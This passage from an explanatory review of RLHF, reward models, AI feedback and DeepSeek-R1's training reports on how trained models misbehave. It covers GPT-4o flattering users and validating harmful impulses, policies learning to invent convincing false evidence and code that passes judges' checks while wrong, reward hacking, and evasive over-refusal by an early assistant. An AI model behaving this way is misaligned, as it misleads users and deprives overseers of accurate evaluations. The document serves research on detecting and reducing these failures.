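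A more practical version estimates the error from how much the score changed at the last retraining. If retraining lowered an answer's score, the method treats the answer as still overrated. This version won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. The reported p-value of 0.029 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give 0.057.

The usual account of iterated training treats each reward model as fixed while the policy trains against it, and the argument is right that this leaves a gap. But the language-model test compares the methods with each other, so it doesn't show that ordinary retraining made the policy worse than it was at the start. Anthropic's and Meta's models improved over several rounds with much larger reward models.

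### How much feedback each round needs

Meta's 1.4 million comparisons are more than most developers can afford, and the problem is worse when only a few experts can judge the outputs. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether written feedback could reduce the number of judgements needed. The expert wrote a detailed assessment and a score for each output they read. A weaker model then learned to grade in the expert's place.

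The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment. First they trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took up to about 100,000 samples, and used the improvement as their benchmark. Training against a weaker grader with no expert feedback achieved 8% of that improvement for Qwen and 39% for Haiku before overoptimisation set in. They then updated the grader with fresh feedback during training, either by changing its instructions or by fine-tuning it.

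| How the expert's feedback reached the grader | Policy | Share of the benchmark improvement | Reduction in expert samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring guide in the grader's instructions | Qwen3-8B | Up to 35% | 50 times |
| Scoring guide in the grader's instructions | Haiku 4.5 | About 35% | 30 times |
| Fine-tuning, fewer samples | Qwen3-8B | About 80% | Up to 20 times |
| Fine-tuning, more samples | Qwen3-8B | 100% | 3 times |
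| Fine-tuning | Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 10 times |

Scoring guides required few resources but soon stopped helping, and for Haiku they did no better than the grader without feedback. Fine-tuning worked much better. The most economical version for Qwen used 3,000 expert assessments at the start and another 1,500 after every 500 training steps.

The written explanations mattered a great deal. When Ye and Benton gave Qwen's grader only the expert's scores, with as much data as in their most expensive version, each update brought the grader back into line with the expert, but overoptimisation returned within 200 steps. A human comparison contains even less information than a score, so a weekly batch of comparisons might also help only briefly under hard optimisation, although the experiment did not test this.

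Ye and Benton found that overoptimisation was difficult to reverse, so in the runs with scoring guides they collected 100 expert judgements every 50 steps to see whether quality had begun to fall. Most of the expert judgements went to these checks and to choosing between candidate guides. Picking the outputs on which the grader was most uncertain, or disagreed most with the expert, worked no better than picking at random.

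The "experts" in this study were Claude Opus models, and each method had only one or two training runs. The savings might differ with human experts, who tire and disagree with one another. Gauthier and colleagues also used a model as the rater, so neither 2026 paper uses human judges to repeat Anthropic's comparison of newer and older labels.

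## GPT-4o, 2025: when people's approval is the wrong signal

Frequent human labels keep a reward model in line with what people choose, but this helps only if people choose well. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It had trained the update partly on users' reactions and tested it on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Within days, OpenAI decided that the new version was flattering people and agreeing with them too readily, and withdrew it.

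OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on 29 April 2025 and is brief. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May with more about the training and testing.

### A reward for thumbs-up

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. These signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

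A thumbs-down is often informative, since it usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI learns less from a thumbs-up than from a rater's comparison, because the user has seen only one reply and can't say whether another would have been better. The user is also the person being flattered, whereas InstructGPT's raters mostly judged answers to other people's prompts.

Adding a signal can change what the policy learns even if the existing signals do not change. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 1.5 points above the frank one. If the thumbs signal has half the weight of the main one, the frank reply leads by 0.25 points. If the two have equal weight, the flattering reply leads by 0.5 points, and training makes flattery more common. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published the real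 weights.

### Good results and uneasy testers

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets for maths, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it.

OpenAI judges these A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The trial therefore relied partly on the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, even if its advice is no better.

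The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch. Some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover it, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

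OpenAI admits that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it endorsed harmful statements. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, many of them for deeply personal advice. A person who asks whether to quit a job may give an encouraging reply a thumbs-up and regret following it a month later, but the rating won't reflect that regret.

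The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

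OpenAI is certain that the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, that the update included the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, and that its tests missed the problem. It is much less sure about the cause. In its first account, OpenAI attributed the "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

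OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the shift larger. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Neither account reports testing this explanation by repeating the training without the thumbs signal and comparing the two models. The explanation is plausible and fits the findings of controlled studies, but the incident alone does not prove it.

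### Errors that more labels reinforce

OpenAI had met a simpler version of this problem in 2017. Its blog post about learning from human comparisons describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so the person watching thought it had a grip. More labels from the same camera would have confirmed the mistake. The researchers instead added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

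Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards that help to explain the difference. R* is what the developer really wants, such as a correct answer. R_human is the judgement of a person with limited time, and R_train is the score used in training. The total error is then

R_train − R* = (R_train − R_human) + (R_human − R*).

The first bracket is the reward model's error, the gap between its score and what raters would say. New comparisons can correct this kind of error, such as the exaggerated preference for long summaries in 2020. The second bracket is the raters' own error, which includes the robot's hand and the copied summaries that raters rewarded in 2019. New comparisons from the same people under the same conditions only make the reward model reproduce this error more faithfully.

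Optimisation can turn a small error by raters into a large one by the policy, even when the reward model predicts the raters' choices perfectly. Suppose that 30% of the reference model's replies agree with a user's mistaken belief, and that raters choose such a reply over a correction 60% of the time. A perfect predictor of those choices will score the agreeable replies about 0.4 points higher. Under the formula for the best policy, the share of agreeable replies rises to 39% with β = 1 and to 96% with β = 0.1.

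*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also identifies the preference data as the root cause. Since removing human bias from the data is often infeasible, it proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with the user. In the example, a penalty of 0.4 points would keep the share of agreeable replies at 30%. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training. It aims only to stop training from adding sycophancy, so any already in the reference model would remain. It could also discourage the policy from agreeing with users who are right, unless the detector can distinguish correct agreement from sycophancy.

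Hiring more raters may not help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that people who label under the same conditions can share a bias, so quality checks based on agreement between raters will not remove it.

### How often people prefer to be agreed with

The workers who compared replies for Anthropic's 2022 assistant tended to favour those that agreed with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used GPT-4 to label 15,000 of these comparisons on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more polite, and then fitted a statistical model to predict the workers' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more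 than about 6 percentage points, so the bias in the data is modest.

To test the preference directly, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty. For each misconception, a model wrote a convincing reply that agreed with it and another that corrected it and explained why. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeable reply above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. This may reflect a preference for detail more than sycophancy. The explained corrections are a fairer comparison, and they usually scored higher than the agreeable replies, but at the hardest level the agreeable reply scored higher 45% of the time.

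People made the same kind of mistake. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the correction that came with an explanation, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of these workers had stated the belief themselves, so they had no reason to feel flattered. ChatGPT's users were rating replies to their own opinions, so they were probably easier to please.

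These percentages come from a deliberately hard test. Sharma and colleagues told the model to deceive and kept the best of 4,096 attempts at each agreeable reply, so the percentages do not measure how often a reward model errs in ordinary use.

In another experiment, the researchers used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of 4,096 replies from a model that was trying to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies were sycophantic, compared with about 25% when an ideal judge always picked a truthful reply if there was one. For about half of these misconceptions, a truthful reply was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher. It did better when the researchers put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation it was scoring, so the network apparently already contained some of the necessary knowledge, which its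 ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

Sycophancy has sources other than human preferences. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of openly available models from five families. Giving up an answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every version after it. But post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, so this result does not show that the reward was the cause.

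### Wrong answers that look right

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF can make wrong answers harder for people to spot. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Judges could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and judges had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

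The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and the researchers paid them more for correct decisions. They evaluated outputs from before and after PPO without knowing which were which. For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model specific to that task and another against a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the problem's two simplest tests. This imitated the judges, who had mostly relied on a few simple tests in a pilot study.

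| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

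The judges put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' work as the original models'. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained reading models had learned to argue more consistently and to invent more convincing evidence, including statistics and quotations. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test a judge tried. One of its programs passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, but only the original model's program failed any of the judge's tests.

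### A dispute about the training

Two years later, the cause of these results is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that training had cut the passages to a few hundred tokens. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage at all. Neither network had the information to identify the correct answer, so the policy could raise its reward only by making its answers sound convincing.

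Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, restored the full passages and switched to a newer language model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the policy's passages and hid them from the reward model again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human judges.

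Wen and colleagues reply, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they hid the passage to simulate real raters, who do not have time to check a long document for every answer. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off text.

The critics are right that the reading task does not show what ordinary RLHF does by default, since a developer would normally let the model see the text it was being asked about. But whatever made the policy persuasive, people who had the full passage in front of them accepted many more wrong answers. The programming result looks more reliable. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

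### Giving raters more to go on

If raters are missing errors, the remedy is to change what they know or how they work. More time should help, but Wen and colleagues did not vary their time limits, so their study can't show how much. Combining several raters' judgements helps somewhat. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, asked people to check 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote 80.6%.

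An AI system that searched the web for evidence did better than either, at 87.7%. It judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of judgements that agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, the system was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the system raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

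Accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters could also see the search results and quotations the system found. Raters relied on the system too much when it also showed its reasoning, verdict and confidence. Evidence alone stopped helping as raters gained practice, and some of the more leading kinds of help became harmful.

AI-written critiques have a similar limit. CriticGPT is an OpenAI model that writes critiques to help raters. Jain and colleagues note that it outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

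A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found that help from AI can make raters miss the very errors they are needed to catch. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Without help, the majority answer of three raters was correct 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a Claude Sonnet model. They erred on partly different questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either gave it would have scored 78.0%.

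The researchers then showed raters three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A second method, in which a Gemini model split the question into parts and filled in most of the answers, produced a similar fall, from 36.2% to 21.8%. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first method and to 84.9% with the second.

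Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so they do not establish that the help caused the falls. If it did, that would be a problem for RLHF, because an assistant built from the same model as the policy will probably share many of its errors, and raters who trust that assistant would then reward those errors. Showing raters evidence without a verdict seems safer, and is closer to what the white lines did for the people watching the robot's hand.

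### Testing the finished model

Most of OpenAI's remedies apply after training. It promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. For training, it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI published its two accounts within days of the incident, so they contain no measurements of whether these changes worked.

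Some tests for sycophancy do not depend on whether anyone likes the replies. Sharma and colleagues asked models factual questions, responded with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and counted how often a model backed down from a correct answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A developer could run such a test before every release.

Looking inside the network is less reliable so far. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activations. This method had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, at recognising faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. On programs from their own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than guessing.

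Tests with known answers also miss much of what went wrong with GPT-4o, because people seldom agree on whether someone should leave a partner or act on their anger. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure sycophancy and finds that none of this work evaluates how people perceive the replies. For personal advice, developers still need people to read the conversations and judge them, as OpenAI's testers did when they said that the model felt slightly off.

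## DeepSeek-R1 and AI feedback: training with fewer human raters

Human ratings are expensive and inconsistent and, as with GPT-4o, sometimes reward the wrong behaviour. Developers have therefore looked for ways to train models with fewer ratings. One is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model, rather than a person, compares the outputs. Lambert notes that RLAIF appeared soon after the rapid growth of RLHF, and that developers use it to replace human labels or add to them. Another way is to have a program check the answer, which works for much of maths and coding.

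The Chinese company DeepSeek used both in training DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it released in 2025. The training shows which parts of the job developers could take away from raters and which parts they were still wary of taking away.

### Sixteen principles in place of harm labels

Anthropic's first assistant often gave flat refusals because human raters had rewarded them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train a harmless model that wasn't evasive, using no human labels of harm. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and had a language model apply them. Under one principle, the model should choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

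In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour. For example, it recommends an app when asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then tell it to criticise its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrite the answer. They repeat this four times per prompt and fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful.

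In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt, and a second language model chooses between them according to one of the principles. The researchers train a reward model on the probability the second model gives to each choice, then proceed as in ordinary RLHF.

| Part of the project | Supplied by people | Supplied by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 | – |
| Prompts designed to provoke harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
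| Comparisons for harmlessness | – | 182,831 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | – |
| Comparisons to evaluate the finished models | About 18,400 | – |

People still supplied over 40% of the comparisons used to train the reward model, and all of those used to evaluate the resulting policy. Crowdworkers found that policy less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

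That comparison was biased towards the AI labels. Workers made the older human labels of harm when they did not have to mark down evasive replies. For the evaluation, the researchers told workers that if two responses were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objections. Workers therefore penalised the older policy for evasiveness that the earlier instructions had encouraged. The AI labels came out ahead, but the model had better instructions than the human labellers, so the result doesn't show that it was the better judge.

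AI labels did not prevent overoptimisation either. When Bai and colleagues trained for too long, the policy became overly harsh in its answers to harmful requests, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. Rewriting a few sentences takes much less work than collecting thousands of new labels, but someone had to notice the problem first.

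### The same comparisons, labelled by a model

Constitutional AI changed both the labeller and the labelling task. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues changed only the labeller. Using the Reddit summaries that OpenAI's raters had compared and Anthropic's conversations, they trained one set of reward models on the original human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. They then trained small policies against these reward models and had people evaluate the outputs.

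| Task and measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the supervised model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the supervised model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (supervised model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. In direct comparisons, people preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. The researchers estimate that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

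They also report that PaLM 2 agreed with the human labels on summaries 78% of the time, compared with 73% to 77% agreement in the 2020 project. The comparison makes the model look a little better than it was, because they kept only pairs on which the human rater was highly confident. On the conversations, the best agreement was 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

AI labels may not need to match human labels perfectly to be useful for training. The smallest PaLM 2 model matched the human labels on summaries only 63% of the time, but people still preferred a policy trained on its labels to the supervised model in 68% of cases. Many of the labelling mistakes may have been random and averaged out.

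There were some signs of systematic mistakes. Several summaries from the policy trained on AI labels ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post had not asked this, similar to the pleas for help in the over-optimised summaries of 2020. The policy trained on human labels made other mistakes, such as inventing the writer's age. In a blind check of 70 examples, people found no significant difference between the two policies in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

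A model that labels cheaply can also keep labelling throughout training. Lee and colleagues tried doing without a separate reward model and had a language model score every output the policy produced. If P(i) is the probability the language model gives to the score i, the output receives

s = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 10·P(10),

which they then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those of a policy whose reward model had learned from the same language model's labels. The researchers suggest two reasons. Training a reward model on the labels may lose information, and a reward model trained on the original policy's outputs goes stale as the policy changes.

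This partly answers the argument for keeping people available during training. Fresh labels came from a program in the Pong ablation and from a language model here, so getting them doesn't in itself require a person. But the scoring model's weights never change, so if it overrates a kind of answer that the policy has just discovered, it will keep overrating such answers throughout training.

### A reward of one or zero

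DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the reward came entirely from rules. In maths, the policy had to put its final answer in a specified place, and a program compared it with a reference answer. In competition programming, a program ran the policy's code on tests. The policy earned a second, equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers.

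The reinforcement learning algorithm was GRPO. For each question the policy wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm judged each answer against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and that, for simplicity, only correctness counts. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.9, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

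R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 512 answers each, about 5.3 million in total, and no human rater judged any of them. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, accuracy reached 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score.

The run also limited drift only loosely. The researchers used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy down but did not keep it near its starting point. They chose this because a policy may need to change a great deal over thousands of steps. With the learned rewards of the earlier cases, such a loose limit would have encouraged the policy to produce nonsense, but a program that compares the answer to a sum with the correct number stays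 accurate however many answers it checks.

The question must have a checkable answer, though. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists the questions used for reinforcement learning.

| Kind of question | Number | What decides the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 26,000 | Match with a reference answer |
| Competition programming | 17,000 | Hidden tests |
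| Bug fixes | 8,000 | The project's unit tests |
| Science | 22,000 | The correct option in a multiple-choice question |
| Logic | 15,000 | An automatic check |
| General requests | 66,000 | A reward model for helpfulness |
| Safety | 12,000 | A reward model for harmlessness |

The researchers left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to determine whether a proof was correct. The last two rows apply to R1, the finished product, but not to R1-Zero.

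Human judgement enters these rewards through the questions, reference answers and tests. People set the competition problems long before DeepSeek used them, and checking an answer against a key takes little effort because someone has already worked out the correct answer. DeepSeek lacked the original tests for one set of programming problems, so it had a model write programs to generate tests. It discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, then kept those that exposed errors in known incorrect solutions.

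R1-Zero may also have benefited from human feedback. The supplement acknowledges that the web pages used for pretraining contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have indirectly picked up some of their abilities. Those models had often been trained with human raters.

### Rules can be gamed too

A program checks only what its author thought to check. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, a policy rewarded for passing two simple tests learned to write incorrect programs that passed them. The science questions have a milder version of this problem. They have four to eight options, so a policy that guesses at random gets the full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time, whatever it wrote before its answer.

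The same weakness appears in maths when a solution reaches the right number through bad reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes recent work that added explicit penalties for spurious steps, because a reward for the final answer does not penalise them. People or a model then have to judge the steps, so the checking becomes less mechanical again.

A rule-based reward can also leave out something that people care about. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. People who looked at the output disliked this, so for R1 the researchers added another program-calculated reward, based on the proportion of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent, left maths scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. The researchers kept it because people prefer readable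 text.

### A preference reward for the last 400 steps

R1 had to write, converse and answer general questions, which R1-Zero did poorly, so DeepSeek's researchers brought people back into the training. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a language model produced more examples in that style, and people checked all of the generated examples. After a first round of reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them for reasoning. Annotators verified the accuracy of model-written reasoning and answers in some of the non-reasoning examples.

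The final round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and only the last 400 used learned reward models to score responses to general requests. The researchers had avoided such models for reasoning tasks because they had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have used a lot of computing and complicated the process. They saw no good alternative for general requests, so they used the models for only a short time. *DeepSeek-R1* states that more steps with a preference reward may lead to reward hacking.

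A graph in the supplement shows the danger. Over about 700 steps, the helpfulness reward model's score trends upwards while the policy solves fewer programming problems from the competition site Codeforces.

The researchers present this as reward hacking, but it is weaker evidence than the 2020 summarisation curve. In that study, people judged the same kind of output that the reward model was scoring, whereas here one line measures helpfulness and the other measures programming. A policy could lose some programming skill while its general answers became more helpful, much as InstructGPT did worse on academic tests. To tell the two explanations apart, people would have to rate the general answers at several points along the curve.

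Whatever the cause, keeping the exposure short seems to have prevented the damage. R1's Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029 during the final round, which also included rule-based rewards for reasoning.

### Written rubrics, scored by a model

Plenty of useful answers can't be matched against a key, and developers have increasingly turned to rubrics for these. A rubric is a list of criteria, and a language model decides whether an answer meets each one. In its simplest form, the reward is a weighted sum,

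r(x, y) = w₁c₁(x, y) + w₂c₂(x, y) + … + w_k c_k(x, y),

where c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if not, and w is the weight of that criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a checked answer as the special case with a single criterion, "matches the reference", and a weight of 1.

Suppose someone asks about chest pain, and the rubric gives 5 points for telling them when to call an ambulance, 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 1 for avoiding jargon. An answer that does all three earns the full 8 points even if it also recommends a dangerous dose of aspirin, because no criterion covers doses. An experienced doctor would spot the problem immediately if they read the answer.

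Rubrics can still improve on a single score. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, one 2026 project got better results by combining checked answers for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones than by using either reward alone. The survey also describes QuRL, which takes the criteria for each question from material on the web.

Other developers get input from specialists. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) cites expert rubrics for evaluating research replication and high-stakes professional reasoning. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) use feedback from subject-matter experts to guide the rewards in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. Writing a criterion is a separate job from checking whether the model applied it sensibly, and a good rubric doesn't guarantee that anyone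 does the checking.

Ye and Benton's scoring guides soon stopped helping, which is a reason to want both. However, a language model served as the expert in that work, and a rubric from a human specialist might give different results.

### Judges that reason first

A model may also judge better if it writes out its reasoning first. When Lee and colleagues prompted PaLM 2 to explain which summary was better before choosing, its agreement with human labels rose from 76.1% to 77.5%. With more detailed instructions, the gain was smaller for summaries and disappeared for judgements of harmlessness.

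Bai and colleagues found that reasoning clearly helped their larger models on a set of 438 comparisons, about half of them newly written to be more challenging. However, once the model had argued for one response, it gave that response a probability near 1, even when the choice was close. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers got better results by limiting every probability to between 40% and 60%.

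DeepSeek used a judge of this kind to label the data for its helpfulness reward model. For each pair of candidate answers, DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, wrote its own answer to the user's request, compared both candidates with it, identified their mistakes and chose one of five verdicts. It judged each pair four times, with the candidates in random order. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear average difference, and made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. This produced 66,000 pairs.

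These precautions deal with random errors and with known biases towards position and length. Four judgements from the same model can't reveal a mistake it makes every time. The trained reward model also gives only a score, so the reasoning behind the labels isn't available when the policy trains.

After the final round, R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of answers to general requests, had risen from 75.6 to 92.3. The gain is large, but the test is rather circular because it resembles R1's training. DeepSeek trained R1 on the judgements of a language model whose instructions followed ArenaHard's format, and ArenaHard uses another language model, a version of GPT-4, as its judge. The supplement also reports R1's ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users vote. This is a more independent check, though flattering answers could raise the ranking if users like to be flattered.

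### Can raters be replaced?

Some researchers regard human comparisons as a costly and noisy stopgap. DeepSeek's researchers come close to this view in *DeepSeek-R1*. They conclude that better reasoning depends on hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing power, not large-scale human annotation. They also argue that imitating people's reasoning limits a model to what people have thought to demonstrate. A researcher quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* says that reward-based training suits maths and code better than people's reading preferences, because those preferences are so subjective.

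Bai and colleagues also argue that a constitution makes training more transparent. Anyone can read 16 principles and object to one of them, but tens of thousands of comparisons are too many to read and summarise. They chose their own principles in a fairly ad hoc way, though, and think a wider group should write future ones.

The opposing view is that AI judges inherit errors, training amplifies them, and only people can notice. Lee and colleagues warn of this themselves and say that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment. Bai and colleagues add that needing less human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people have barely observed.

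The split used earlier for raters' errors helps to show what is at stake. With an AI labeller, it has three parts:

R_train − R* = (R_train − R_AI) + (R_AI − R_human) + (R_human − R*).

More AI labels can shrink only the first part of the error, the gap between the reward model and the AI judge. The second part is the gap between the judge and human raters, and the third is the gap between the raters and what the developer wants. The last two can offset each other. If raters overrate a padded answer by 0.4 points and the AI judge overrates it by only 0.1, replacing the raters is an improvement. This does happen, since Gemini's search system checked facts better than individual people did. The two gaps can also add up, and a developer who looks only at the AI judge's scores cannot tell which is happening.

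Software can therefore catch some mistakes without a person's help. A compiler catches errors that tired programmers miss, and a second model may catch some of the first one's mistakes. But the experiments with ensembles showed that models trained on similar text miss many of the same mistakes, and adding more judges of the same kind doesn't fix this.

One compromise is to use many AI labels and correct their bias with a smaller number of careful human labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes theoretical guarantees that this combination can recover human preferences. It is less clear how well it works in practice. When Lee and colleagues combined the two kinds of label, they did no better than with human labels alone, though they think other ways of combining them might work better.

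DeepSeek was more cautious in practice than its conclusion about annotation might suggest. Its researchers trained for thousands of steps without raters on tasks where they had a reliable check. For tasks without one, such as writing, they used human annotation to create the supervised data and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.
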